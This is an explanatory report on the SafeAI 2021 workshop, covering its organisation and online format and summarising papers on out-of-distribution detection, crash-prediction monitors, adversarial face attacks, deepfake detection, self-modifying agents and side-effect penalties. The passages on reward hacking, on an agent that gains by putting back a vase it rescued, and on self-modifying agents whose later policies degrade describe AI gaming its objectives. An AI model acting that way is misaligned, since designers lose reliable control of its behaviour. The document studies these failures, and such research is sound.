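# SafeAI 2021: the third AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety, held online

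## How the workshop was organised and held online

SafeAI 2021 was a one-day research workshop on the safety of artificial intelligence, held online on 8 February 2021. It was part of AAAI-21, the thirty-fifth yearly conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society for AI researchers. The programme had thirteen full papers and eleven posters, on subjects as varied as fake videos, self-driving cars and agents that can modify themselves.

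AAAI workshops are small meetings attached to the main conference, most a day long, where researchers with a common interest present and discuss work. AAAI announced 26 workshops for 8 and 9 February 2021 and let people register for a workshop without registering for the conference. SafeAI published its papers with CEUR-WS, a free online series for workshop proceedings. Authors keep their copyright but cannot withdraw a paper once it has been published.

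Four themes recur in the papers. Robustness is a model's ability to keep working when its inputs are altered, by chance or by an attacker. Uncertainty concerns how far to trust a model's stated confidence, especially on inputs unlike its training data. Assurance means using tests, proofs and arguments to justify confidence that a system is safe enough to use. Alignment is how well an AI system's goals match what people want of it.

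The series began in Honolulu on 27 January 2019 with 22 papers, according to *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, a co-organiser. The second edition took place in New York on 7 February 2020. The third met online because of COVID-19, according to the preface to its proceedings, *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021).

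In August 2021 the same team ran a sister workshop, also online, at IJCAI, another large AI conference. The team's eight members and Gabriel Pedroza, of the French research body CEA, edited the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2021* (2021). SafeAI stayed online in 2022 and held its fifth edition in Washington DC in February 2023. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023) summarised that edition in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)*. The 2023 edition seems to have been the last, since SafeAI is missing from both AAAI's 2024 workshop schedule and the 49 workshops that Alon, Annunziata and colleagues list in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference*.

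### The organisers and the programme committee

The same eight people chaired the workshop as in New York, and they came from communities that seldom meet. John McDermid of the University of York, Huáscar Espinoza of CEA LIST, a French public research institute, and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the aerospace company Lockheed Martin had experience in safety engineering, the discipline that certifies aircraft, trains and industrial plant. Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool, José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València and Xin Cynthia Chen of the University of Hong Kong were AI and machine learning researchers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, were closer to the study of long-term and catastrophic risk. These backgrounds overlap. Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, for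 example, co-wrote one of the posters.

The programme committee, which reviewed the submissions, had 55 members, including the co-chairs, and included people from both universities and companies. Among them were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, known for his warnings about AI systems with badly specified goals, and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, known for her research on the side effects of agents' actions. Other members included Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova, who works on AI ethics and had given a keynote at the first edition, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars. The committee also had reviewers from Renault, NVIDIA, Intel and the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO.

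It is harder to tell how much this mixture of fields affected the reviews of individual papers. At least two committee members read each submission, for a minimum of 88 reviews, or fewer than two per member. Two test engineers could therefore have been the only reviewers of a paper on testing neural networks. People from different fields were more likely to exchange ideas in the sessions, where they had to comment on one another's work.

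### The call, the selection and the proceedings

In its call for papers SafeAI listed 18 topics, which the organisers had carried over unchanged from SafeAI's call of the year before. Many of them would be familiar to any safety engineer: system architectures, verification and validation, monitoring of a system while it runs, standards and certification, and industrial experience in fields such as health care and cars. Others came from research on alignment. They included:

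- negative side effects, meaning harm that an agent does in pursuing its task because its reward did not mention it;
- reward hacking, where an agent collects its reward in a way its designers did not intend;
- corrigibility and interruptibility, or whether people can still correct or stop a system;
- scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work is too extensive or too difficult for people to check in full;
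- the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is not confined to one kind of task.

The list also included accountability and legal liability, human-machine interaction and safety education. The accepted work covered the listed topics unevenly. Three titles concern automated driving and two concern side effects, but none mentions corrigibility, oversight or general intelligence. Titles are only a rough guide to content, and a workshop can select only from what people submit.

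Authors could submit a full technical paper of six to eight pages, a position paper of four to six pages, or a one-page proposal for a talk. The deadline was 13 November 2020 and decisions were due at the beginning of December, so reviewers had about three weeks. Review was single-blind, meaning that authors were not told who reviewed their papers. Reviewers could see authors' names unless the authors chose to submit anonymously.

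The committee received 44 submissions and accepted 13 as full papers (29.5%). It also accepted 1 talk and 11 posters, for an overall acceptance rate of 56.8%. It is unclear which talk the committee accepted. The timetable lists only two talks outside the paper sessions, both labelled as invited, though one of them may have been submitted through the call.

Several people had more than one role. Rob Ashmore of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory sat on the programme committee, presented a full paper and commented on the papers in another session. Sandhya Saisubramanian of the University of Massachusetts Amherst was a committee member and an invited speaker. Such overlaps are common in a small field, but under single-blind review they mean that some reviewers knew they were judging a fellow committee member's work. Espinoza and colleagues do not explain in the preface how they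 handled these cases.

All eight co-chairs edited the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2021 (SafeAI 2021)* (2021), volume 2808 of CEUR-WS. Chen submitted the files on 22 January 2021, and the volume appeared on 7 February, so participants could read the papers a day before they heard the talks.

The volume contains all 13 full papers but only 10 of the 11 posters. *Correct-by-Construction Multi-Label Classification Networks*, by Eleonora Giunchiglia and Thomas Lukasiewicz, is in the programme but not in the contents list for *SafeAI@AAAI 2021* on dblp, an online bibliography of computer science. The likeliest explanation is that the two authors opted out, as the call expressly allowed. Researchers often have reason to do so when they hope to publish in a journal or at a larger conference. Neither the organisers nor the two authors gave a reason in the proceedings,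 so this is an inference.

### The programme of the day

SafeAI published the timetable in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is the same as British time in February. The table below also lists who ran each session.

| Start (UTC) | Item | Chair | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Welcome | | |
| 8:05 | Keynote: Christophe Gabreau (Airbus), Beatrice Pesquet-Popescu (Thales) and Fateh Kaakai (Thales) | | |
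| 8:50 | Session 1: Dynamic Safety and Anomaly Assessment (3 papers) | Espinoza | Chen, Ashmore |
| 9:50 | Four poster pitches, then posters and coffee | | |
| 10:30 | Invited talk: Juliette Mattioli (Thales) and Rodolphe Gelin (Renault) | | |
| 10:50 | Session 2: Safety Considerations for the Assurance of AI-based Systems (3 papers) | Chen | Huang, Espinoza |
| 11:50 | Four poster pitches, then posters and lunch | | |
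| 13:00 | Invited talk: Sandhya Saisubramanian (University of Massachusetts Amherst) | | |
| 13:20 | Session 3: Adversarial Machine Learning and Trustworthiness (3 papers) | Mallah | Hernández-Orallo, Vakkuri |
| 14:20 | Three poster pitches, then posters and coffee | | |
| 15:00 | Session 4: Safe Autonomous Agents (4 papers) | Hernández-Orallo | Ó hÉigeartaigh, Mallah |
| 16:20 | Wrap-up and best paper award | | |

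The keynote introduced a joint European and American effort to write standards for AI in aviation. The organisers had not yet chosen the keynote when they finished the preface. Mattioli and Gelin spoke about tools for trusted AI in industry, and Saisubramanian about avoiding negative side effects.

The organisers designed the paper sessions to leave room for debate. Each presenter spoke for ten minutes. Two discussants, whom the organisers had assigned in advance, then critically reviewed the session's papers and opened a debate with the presenters and the audience, while the chair kept time and called on speakers. In an hour-long session with three papers, talks took thirty minutes and discussion the other thirty. The last session, with four papers in eighty minutes, was also split evenly between talks and discussion.

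The organisers defended the short talks in their guidance to participants, which appears on *SafeAI 2021*, an event page on CPS-VO, a website for researchers in cyber-physical systems. They wrote that a workshop talk "can, at best, be an advert for the paper" and that longer, more detailed talks might alienate people from other disciplines. This is a sensible argument for an audience that might include both specialists in aviation certification and people who study reward functions. It depends on the discussants having read the papers closely. Six of the eight discussants were co-chairs, so the organisers took on most of that work themselves. The other two were Ashmore and Ville Vakkuri, an author of one of the posters.

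In their opening slides, *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, the organisers (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2021) asked participants to be critical but constructive. They acknowledged that, with so many perspectives at the workshop, any of the day's papers could be criticised harshly, since every author had probably missed some important issue.

Poster authors each gave a two-minute pitch in one of three groups, then met interested participants in an online exhibition during the coffee and lunch breaks.

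The candidates for the best paper award were the papers with the highest review scores from the committee, and participants voted for the winner during the day on Mentimeter, a live polling website. SafeAI announced that Saasha Nair, Sina Shafaei, Daniel Auge and Alois Knoll won for their evaluation of networks that predict crashes in a driving simulator.

### What going online changed

Much of the 2021 format was already in place the year before, though it might look like an adaptation to the pandemic. The published programme for SafeAI 2020, in New York, has the same two-minute pitches, debate panels and discussants. In that year's opening slides, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) also announced a Mentimeter vote and promised to put the presentations on the website.

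The organisers divided the time much as they had in New York in 2020. In both years they allotted 20 minutes of session time per full paper, which came to 280 minutes for 14 papers in 2020 and 260 minutes for 13 in 2021. Posters had two hours of exhibition time each year. The 2021 day was half an hour shorter, with four sessions instead of five and 11 posters on the programme instead of 15. The only visible change to the debates was that every session had two discussants in 2021, while the 2020 sessions with a named discussant had one each. The organisers did not explain whether they doubled the number to keep an online discussion going or simply found more volunteers.

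The move online most clearly affected who could comfortably take part. Vancouver was still the named host city of AAAI-21, but the workshop ran from 8:00 to 16:30 UTC, which was midnight to 8:30 in Vancouver and on the American west coast. In France and Spain it ran from 9:00 to 17:30, an ordinary working day, and in Hong Kong from 16:00 until after midnight. These hours suited the organisers, five of whom worked in Europe, and most of the invited speakers, who came from European companies. Saisubramanian, the only invited speaker from an American institution, had a slot at 13:00 UTC, which was 8:00 in Massachusetts.

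An online workshop removes the cost of travel, but participants are still in different time zones, so the timetable determines who has to attend at inconvenient hours. The organisers seem to have recognised this. For the 2022 edition, also held online, they spread the programme over two days and started the first at 13:00 UTC. They stated in SafeAI's *Program* that they had fitted the timetable to the speakers' time zones.

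Informal conversation is a large part of the reason for attending a workshop, but it is more difficult to assess. SafeAI's timetable lists a "virtual coffee break" and a "virtual lunch" without naming a platform or describing how people would meet. Other workshops at the same conference gave more detail in the summaries that Aakur, Aha and colleagues collected for AAAI's online magazine. The organisers of AI for Behavior Change, a workshop on using AI to help people make better choices, held a lunchtime session on Gather, a platform where participants move around a virtual space and talk to those nearby. They set up separate rooms for topics such as the design of interventions and the use of observational data, and reported very positive feedback on the conversations. A workshop on learning with graphs gave each author a breakout room on Zoom. Both accounts come from the workshops' own organisers,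 who had little reason to report poor attendance, but they show that online alternatives to informal conversation in person existed at AAAI-21.

Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo, Chen and Huang wrote SafeAI's contribution to Aakur and colleagues. It lists the subjects of each session but does not recount the debates, include participant feedback or discuss the online format. This is a real loss because the organisers had set aside half of the session time for discussion. The papers permanently record the presenters' views, but there is no comparable record of how the discussants and audience responded.

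The organisers did not give an attendance figure, and numbers from other AAAI-21 workshops vary too much to suggest one. A workshop on financial data had an audience of 40 to 50, from more than ten countries. One on human-machine dialogue had over 500 registrations, while each of its earlier editions had drawn a little over 60, so going online could widen an audience considerably, at least as measured by registrations. The number of votes in SafeAI's best paper poll would have set a lower limit on attendance, but the organisers announced the winner without the count.

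## Experiments with trained neural networks

Six of the thirteen full papers tested neural networks, mostly on images and video. These six made up the first and third sessions. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Training does not guarantee correct outputs for inputs unlike those examples, and a network may assign high confidence to a wrong output.

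### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

An "out-of-distribution" input is one unlike the training data. A system that recognised such inputs could stop or ask a person for help. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to detect them with an ordinary, already trained network.

Their method uses the network's features, the list of numbers into which it converts an input before choosing a label. Such a list can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. Huang and colleagues observed that unfamiliar inputs of many kinds end up close together in this space, around a point they call F*, while familiar inputs lie further away. Their score for an input x is its distance from that point:

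FSSD(x) = ||F(x) − F*||

Here F(x) is the position of x in the feature space, and the double bars denote the length of the difference. A small value means the input is unfamiliar. To locate F*, the researchers average the features that the network produces for images of pure random noise, which they regard as the least familiar input possible.

The reason unfamiliar inputs gather in one place has to do with how features move during training. At the start the weights are random, and the features of all inputs, familiar or not, sit close to F*. Training then changes the weights to reduce the errors on the training examples x₁, x₂ and so on. Each change also shifts the features of inputs outside the training set, at a speed that Huang and colleagues write, in slightly different notation, as

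dF(x)/dt = −Σₘ Θ(x, xₘ) gₘ

The term gₘ is the correction from training example xₘ, and it is the same for every x. Θ(x, xₘ) measures how strongly a weight change that moves the features of xₘ also moves those of x. Θ is large when x resembles the training examples, so the features of x move far from their starting point, and small when x has little in common with them, so its features stay near F*. FSSD is therefore roughly the distance that an input's features have moved. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network trained on handwritten digits. The features of digits and of clothing pictures overlapped at first, but the digit features then moved away while the clothing features stayed near where they started.

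The argument is not a proof, because it assumes that all inputs start from the same point, which is only approximately true, and because Θ becomes a fixed measure of similarity only in an idealised network of infinite width. The main evidence for the method is its test results.

Huang and colleagues reported their results as AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. They compared FSSD with six other methods, including the simplest, which treats low confidence in the network's answer as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

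| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | FSSD | Best other method | Network's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (small photos of ten kinds of object) | SVHN (photos of house numbers) | 99.5% | 99.1% | 89.9% |
| Photos of dogs | Photos of other things | 93.1% | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| Sharp photos of celebrities | Blurry photos of celebrities | 78.3% | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| Celebrity photos from the web (MS-1M) | Faces from video (IJB-C) | 86.7% | 82.5% | 60.0% |
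| Genomes of bacteria, before 2011 | Genomes of bacteria, after 2016 | 74.8% | 70.6% | 69.6% |

FSSD was barely ahead on the first two pairs. Its lead was larger on faces, where the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input lies from the nearest class of training data, came second on the web and video images. Unlike FSSD, that method needs the training data during detection. Even at 86.7%, FSSD makes many mistakes. With a threshold that classifies 80% of one group correctly, it misclassifies 22% of the other, compared with 30% for the Mahalanobis method. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no method did very well on blurry faces.

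The method also depends more on the unfamiliar data than the use of random noise suggests. The final score is a weighted sum of distances from several layers of the network, computed after a small adjustment to the input. The researchers chose the layer weights and the size of the adjustment using a validation set of 1,000 images from each pair of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, so the detector that scored 99.5% on house numbers had already been tuned on images of house numbers.

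Huang and colleagues' analysis of the layers suggests that the best weights depend on the kind of unfamiliar input, which the engineers of a deployed system cannot know in advance. Photos of dogs and of other things look much alike in the early layers, which respond to simple properties of an image, whereas CIFAR10 and SVHN differ in every layer. The comparison with the Mahalanobis method is fairer than the absolute scores, because Huang and colleagues tuned both methods in the same way. They also added noise to the test images after tuning on clean ones, and FSSD still performed well. A stricter test would tune the detector on one kind of unfamiliar data and try it on another.

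### Predicting crashes in a simulator

*An Evaluation of “Crash Prediction Networks” (CPN) for Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, by Nair, Shafaei and colleagues, was voted the best paper of the day by participants. It deals with self-driving cars, which are bound to meet unfamiliar conditions. Nair, Shafaei and colleagues (2019) had presented the idea of crash prediction networks at the first SafeAI workshop, in *Monitoring Safety of Autonomous Vehicles with Crash Prediction Network*. There they asked, among other things, how well one learned system can supervise another, and the 2021 paper gave a first answer.

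A crash prediction network monitors the software that drives a car. It takes the camera images and the action the software proposes, such as turning or braking, and classifies the combination as safe or unsafe. The car carries out the action if it is classified as safe, and otherwise switches to a fail-safe mode, which might mean pulling over or handing control to a person. Older monitors rely on limits that engineers write down in advance, which are difficult to specify for a neural network that has learned its behaviour from data.

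Nair and colleagues trained the monitor in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. They ran a driving agent in the simulated streets and recorded its actions, any crashes and the images from three cameras on the car's bonnet. This gave them 18,000 images for training and 9,000 for testing, with a third of each set unsafe. The test images came from two simulated towns that were not used in training. The researchers converted the images to greyscale because the monitor only had to detect obstacles, whatever their type.

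They compared two monitor designs. The first used a single frame, which cannot show whether the car ahead is approaching or driving away. The second used the last ten frames and could detect movement. The most important measure was recall, the share of unsafe cases that the monitor caught. Precision, the share of its alarms that were justified, shows how often it would interrupt for no reason.

| Network | Test images | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
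|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | Clear weather | 0.57 | 0.77 | 80.2% |
| Single frame, missed crashes penalised double | Clear weather | 0.68 | 0.74 | 81.3% |
| Ten frames | Clear weather | 0.74 | 0.87 | 87.7% |
| Ten frames | Clear weather, smaller set | 0.75 | 0.88 | 88.2% |
| Ten frames | Rain | 0.45 | 0.79 | 77.7% |

Of the 3,000 unsafe cases, the single-frame network missed about 1,290 and the ten-frame network about 780. Information about movement clearly helped, but it does not account for the whole difference in recall. When Nair and colleagues doubled the training penalty for missing a crash, the single-frame network's recall rose to 0.68, closing almost two-thirds of the gap with the ten-frame network. They later called the gains from this change negligible, which is fair for accuracy but hardly for recall, the measure they had said mattered most. The ten-frame network's clearer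 advantage is that it both caught more crashes and raised fewer false alarms, though it took ten times as long to give an answer.

The improvement disappeared in rain. The researchers had trained the monitor in clear weather, and the ten-frame network missed more than half of the unsafe cases on rainy images.

Nair and colleagues then tested whether the monitor could at least indicate when its predictions were unreliable. They used Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction several times with random parts of the network switched off and uses the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty. For the single-frame network, the average uncertainty was 0.0163 on clear test images and 0.0212 in rain. It was higher in rain, as it should be, but an average over thousands of images does not show whether the uncertain cases were the ones the monitor got wrong, which is information a car would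 need. In rain, this version also failed in the opposite way from the ten-frame network, catching 69% of the unsafe cases but with more than half of its alarms false.

Estimating uncertainty also made the single-frame network ten times slower, and the ten-frame network with uncertainty had a recall of only 0.63. That drop in recall may be partly due to the set-up, because the researchers trained both uncertainty versions to a similar validation accuracy of about 80% in order to compare them.

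### Confidence, attacks and generated images

A detector's confidence scores are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the objects it reports with 80% confidence are really there. In *From Black-box to White-box*, Schwaiger, Henne and colleagues (2021) studied the calibration of detectors that draw boxes around people in photos. These detectors first produce many overlapping boxes for each person, then a clean-up step keeps the most confident box and deletes its near-duplicates. For Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, the average gap between confidence and actual precision was 4.6% before the clean-up and 9.4% after it, and the scores of the surviving boxes were too high. With a looser definition of a correct box, the gap grew less, from 6.9% to 7.8%. A second detector, RetinaNet, was underconfident before the clean-up and had a slightly smaller error afterwards. Schwaiger and colleagues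 could correct the scores at either stage, but if they did so before the clean-up, the clean-up made them miscalibrated again. Until someone finds a better way to merge boxes, it makes sense to check calibration on the boxes that the rest of the system receives.

The third session covered deliberate deception. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network misidentifies it, such as a photo of one person that a face recognition system accepts as another. One defence is to use several networks and train them to differ, so that an attack that works on one fails on the others. Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness for Face Recognition*, found that an existing version of this defence did not make face recognition more robust. Face recognition compares features instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, and each network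 has its own coordinate system for those features. Two networks can therefore place a face in different directions without differing in any useful way. Amada and colleagues gave three networks the same final-layer weights, so that their features could be compared, and then trained those features to differ. The combined networks resisted attacks better than the alternatives they tried and lost no accuracy, scoring 95.2% on one standard test against 94.2% for a single network. They let the attacker keep altering an image until the impersonation succeeded, so the defence made attacks harder but did not prevent them. They acknowledged that their evaluation was narrower than others.

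Robust face recognition is still an open problem, and *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition intended to make progress on it. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that testing robustness with real attacks takes considerable expertise and that formal analysis is extremely slow, and it proposes a ready-made set of altered faces instead. A poster at SafeAI 2021 extended the study of adversarial attacks from images to the tabular data used in fraud detection.

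Hyatt and Lee (2021), of the US Army's research laboratory, studied networks that fill in missing detail in *Multi-Modal Generative Adversarial Networks Make Realistic and Diverse but Untrustworthy Predictions*. Many sharp pictures are consistent with one blurred picture, so a trustworthy network should produce the various possibilities in the right proportions. They blurred small pictures of clothing and trained networks to restore them. The results were varied and looked real, but they concluded that the statistics were substantially wrong. Much of their evidence is indirect. The network turns a blurred picture and a string of random numbers into a sharp picture, and a second network should be able to recover the random numbers from the result. Instead, the second network's outputs were close to zero whatever the numbers had been. The reconstructed pictures also lacked rare details such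 as text and symbols. A network could in principle get the proportions right without being reversible in this way, so the test is more useful for warning of an error than for measuring it. *How Good Are Deep Generative Models for Solving Inverse Problems?* (2023) examined newer kinds of generator on similar tasks, including restoring and colouring images, and found that the reliability of their uncertainty estimates varied. A method called CHIMLE did best, ahead of the diffusion models it was tested against.

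The last paper in this group, *DeepFakesON-Phys* (Hernandez-Ortega, Tolosana and colleagues, 2020), describes a way to detect deepfakes, videos in which software has replaced one person's face with another's, by looking for a pulse. Each heartbeat changes the colour of the skin too faintly for the eye to see, but a camera can record the change. The researchers started with a network trained to estimate heart rate from video and retrained only its last layers to tell real faces from fake ones. It reached an AUROC of 99.9% on one collection of deepfakes and 98.2% on another. The people in the test videos did not appear in the training videos, which is a strength. However, the researchers trained a separate detector for each collection and left fakes made by unfamiliar methods to future work. Many of the rival detectors had not been trained on the collections on which they were scored, so the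 large lead over them is difficult to interpret, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

They also concluded that the makers of deepfakes were not paying attention to the pulse, but detectors can no longer rely on that. Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues (2025), in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, measured valid heart rates in recent deepfakes and found that the signal correlated with the pulse in the video that had driven the fake. The heartbeat carried over from the original footage without anyone adding it on purpose. The same was true of deepfakes from a public dataset. Early experiments suggest that detectors could still check whether blood flows plausibly through the different parts of a face. Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the German institute where the team works, also recommends cryptographic markers that would let viewers verify where a video came from.

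### The limits of benchmark and simulator evidence

Simulators allow experiments that would be unacceptable on a road. Nair and colleagues collected 9,000 unsafe cases in simulation, where they could also control when it rained. Shared benchmarks allow a meaningful comparison between two methods if both are tested on the same images after the same tuning.

Predicting how a deployed system would behave from such scores is much harder. In the crash prediction tests, a third of the cases were unsafe, whereas on a real road almost every moment is safe. The published precision and recall imply that the ten-frame network raised roughly 330 false alarms on 6,000 safe cases, or about 5.5%. A monitor that checked the road ten times a second and erred at that rate would raise a false alarm about every two seconds. This is only an illustration, since errors tend to cluster and quiet roads may be easier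 than the test cases, but it shows that a precision of 0.87 on the test cases is a poor guide to performance when crashes are rare.

The monitor also only classified recorded cases and never took control of a car. Nair and colleagues left the fail-safe mode out of their study, so the number of crashes it would have prevented is unknown. A correct warning can come too late, and pulling over has its own dangers. Testing in new towns was a sensible way to check that the network had not merely memorised streets, but all the towns came from the same simulator.

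Deepfakes pose a further problem because the methods for making them change while the benchmark stays the same. A detector can keep its 99.9% score on a collection from 2020 even if it misses fakes made with newer software.

Failures are often more informative than successes in these experiments. If a monitor misses most crashes in simulated rain, engineers have no reason to trust it in real rain. Hyatt and Lee chose simple pictures of clothing for a similar reason. They argue that if a powerful network cannot learn the statistics of an easy dataset, people should assume that networks of the same family are statistically unreliable until someone shows otherwise.

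## Proofs, arguments and simulations about autonomous agents

The fourth paper session dealt with agents, systems that choose a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. An agent's mistakes can build up because each action changes the situation for the next. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. Of the four full papers, only one involved training an agent, while another proved a theorem and the other two argued from examples. A poster on side effects presented a second set of simulations.

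### A theorem about self-modification

An agent with enough influence over its surroundings might find ways to change its own program, for instance by exploiting bugs or manipulating its operator. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a rational agent would still keep its goals, since a future version with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. Everitt and colleagues proved a formal version of this in 2016, showing that the option to self-modify is harmless to a perfectly rational agent that foresees the consequences of each change and judges them by its current goals. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that this guarantee fails for an agent that sometimes chooses slightly suboptimal actions.

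In their model the agent makes two choices at every step: an action in the world, and the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that it will use at the next step. It gains between 0 and 1 unit of value per step. It also discounts the future, so that value k steps ahead counts only γᵏ as much as value now, where γ is a number below 1. The most it can attain in total is therefore 1/(1−γ). Tětek and colleagues call an agent an ε-optimizer if its choices cost it at most ε of this total. They proved that by step t a self-modifying ε-optimizer may be losing as much as

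min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

of the value still attainable from that step on. The proof is short. Suppose the policy in use at step t loses an amount δ. From the first step, that loss looks smaller, because discounting shrinks it to γ^(t−1)δ. The agent's first choice may cost up to ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). This limit grows exponentially until there is nothing left to lose.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the attainable value is 100. The upper limit on the loss starts at 0.01, passes 2 after about 530 steps and reaches the full 100 after about 917. Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent that comes close to this limit. It switches from one policy to the next at each step, and with these numbers it would choose the best action for 917 steps and the worst one from then on. Measured from the first step, this plan loses slightly less than 0.01 in value. Heavier discounting speeds up the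 collapse, which could come after 66 steps with γ = 0.9.

Anyone who really cares that little about the distant future has lost only 0.01. But designers often discount the future because long-term planning is too hard to compute, and then the later losses matter to them in full.

By contrast, the loss from errors in what the agent knows does not grow over time. If an agent optimises perfectly but its measure of value is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) = 2, however long it runs, because it never adopts a policy that is worse by its own standards. The loss from wrong beliefs about the environment is also stable, but it can be very large. With the same numbers, Tětek and colleagues' formula for wrong beliefs gives a limit of 99.5 out of 100, which they proved accurate to within a factor of two. The three errors are also measured in different units, with ε being a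 share of total value in the first case, value per step in the second and probability in the third. The results therefore show which losses can grow over time, but not which flaw is worst.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time, that its goals neither reward nor punish doing so, and that no person can step in to correct it. Tětek and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that even a limited ability to self-modify may add up over a long time. They analyse only the worst case, since a guarantee has to cover it, and note that not every such agent would do this badly. They leave open what happens if errors are random and usually small, or if the agent can reason about its own fallibility.

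The comparison with agents that cannot self-modify also needs care, because a fixed policy can depend on what has happened so far and so could also act perfectly for 917 steps and then badly. Tětek and colleagues exclude this by describing an ε-optimizer as close to the best in every situation, but their theorem requires the self-modifying agent to be close to the best only at the start. They proved that nothing in the model keeps later policies good, but did not identify anything that makes them worse.

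### Penalties for changing the world

In the theorem, an error in the agent's goals is small at every step. Real reward functions can be much further off, because designers leave things out, and negative side effects are the result. An impact regularizer is a penalty, added to the agent's reward, for changing its surroundings. The idea is that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a large change is likely to be for the worse. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, examined penalties of the form

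R = R_spec − λ·d(state, baseline)

R_spec is the reward the designers wrote down, d measures how far the actual state deviates from a baseline state, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Lindner and colleagues argued from examples, without running experiments, that the choices of baseline, d and λ can each go wrong.

The obvious baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent can do best by taking the vase off the belt, collecting the reward and putting the vase back. An alternative baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent did nothing from the previous step onwards, which removes any incentive to undo earlier actions.

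Sometimes, though, people want an agent to undo an action. An agent on its way to the shops opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent shuts the door behind it. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Lindner and colleagues concluded that neither baseline is satisfactory. A good baseline would let an agent undo the steps it took to complete a task, but not the results of the task.

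Inaction can also be unsafe, for example when the agent is driving a car on a motorway. In a chaotic environment, almost any action changes details such as the later weather, so a heavy penalty stops the agent from acting at all, while a light one may fail to prevent real harm. Better predictions make this worse because the agent foresees more of the differences it will cause.

The second choice is how to measure deviation. One measure, relative reachability, counts the states that the agent has put out of reach. Another, attainable utility preservation, measures how much the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals has changed. Simpler measures can mislead. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of its waste. The system may pick a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces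 a lot of harmless oxygen. No value of λ solves this, since a high one shuts down the plant and a low one still allows the toxic reaction. The same penalty would discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even at no cost. To tell good changes from bad ones, designers have to specify what they value, which the regularizer was meant to make unnecessary.

Some evidence suggests that a rough measure can still work. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, tested attainable utility preservation on four tasks in SafeLife, a simulated grid world for studying side effects. Protecting the agent's ability to pursue a single, randomly generated goal was enough to preserve its ability to do what the designers wanted. This is surprising, but SafeLife contains nothing like the toxic waste in the example of the plant.

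The third choice is λ. Designers commonly start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. The range of good values can be very narrow, so a single reduction may skip it and take the agent from doing nothing to causing harm.

Lindner and colleagues proposed several remedies. For tasks with a clear goal, a diagram of causes and effects could identify the consequences of reaching it. The agent should leave those alone but could undo its other effects. In chaotic environments, designers could compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, rather than two particular histories, so that chance differences would largely cancel out. As far as Lindner and colleagues knew, no one had turned this idea into a working method. They also called for better tools for testing reward functions in unfamiliar situations, and suggested that an agent could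 treat a high penalty as a reason to ask a person for guidance. Asking seems the most practical remedy for cases like the chemical plant, where the missing information is a human judgement, but it depends on someone being available to answer.

Saisubramanian's invited talk was on the same problem. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), a survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, covers other methods as well as impact regularizers. In another paper, the three had the agent learn a separate penalty for side effects and reduce it while staying close to the best possible performance on its task. Designers then have to decide how much performance to give up for safety, which is easier to think about than the value of λ.

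### Side effects in SafeLife

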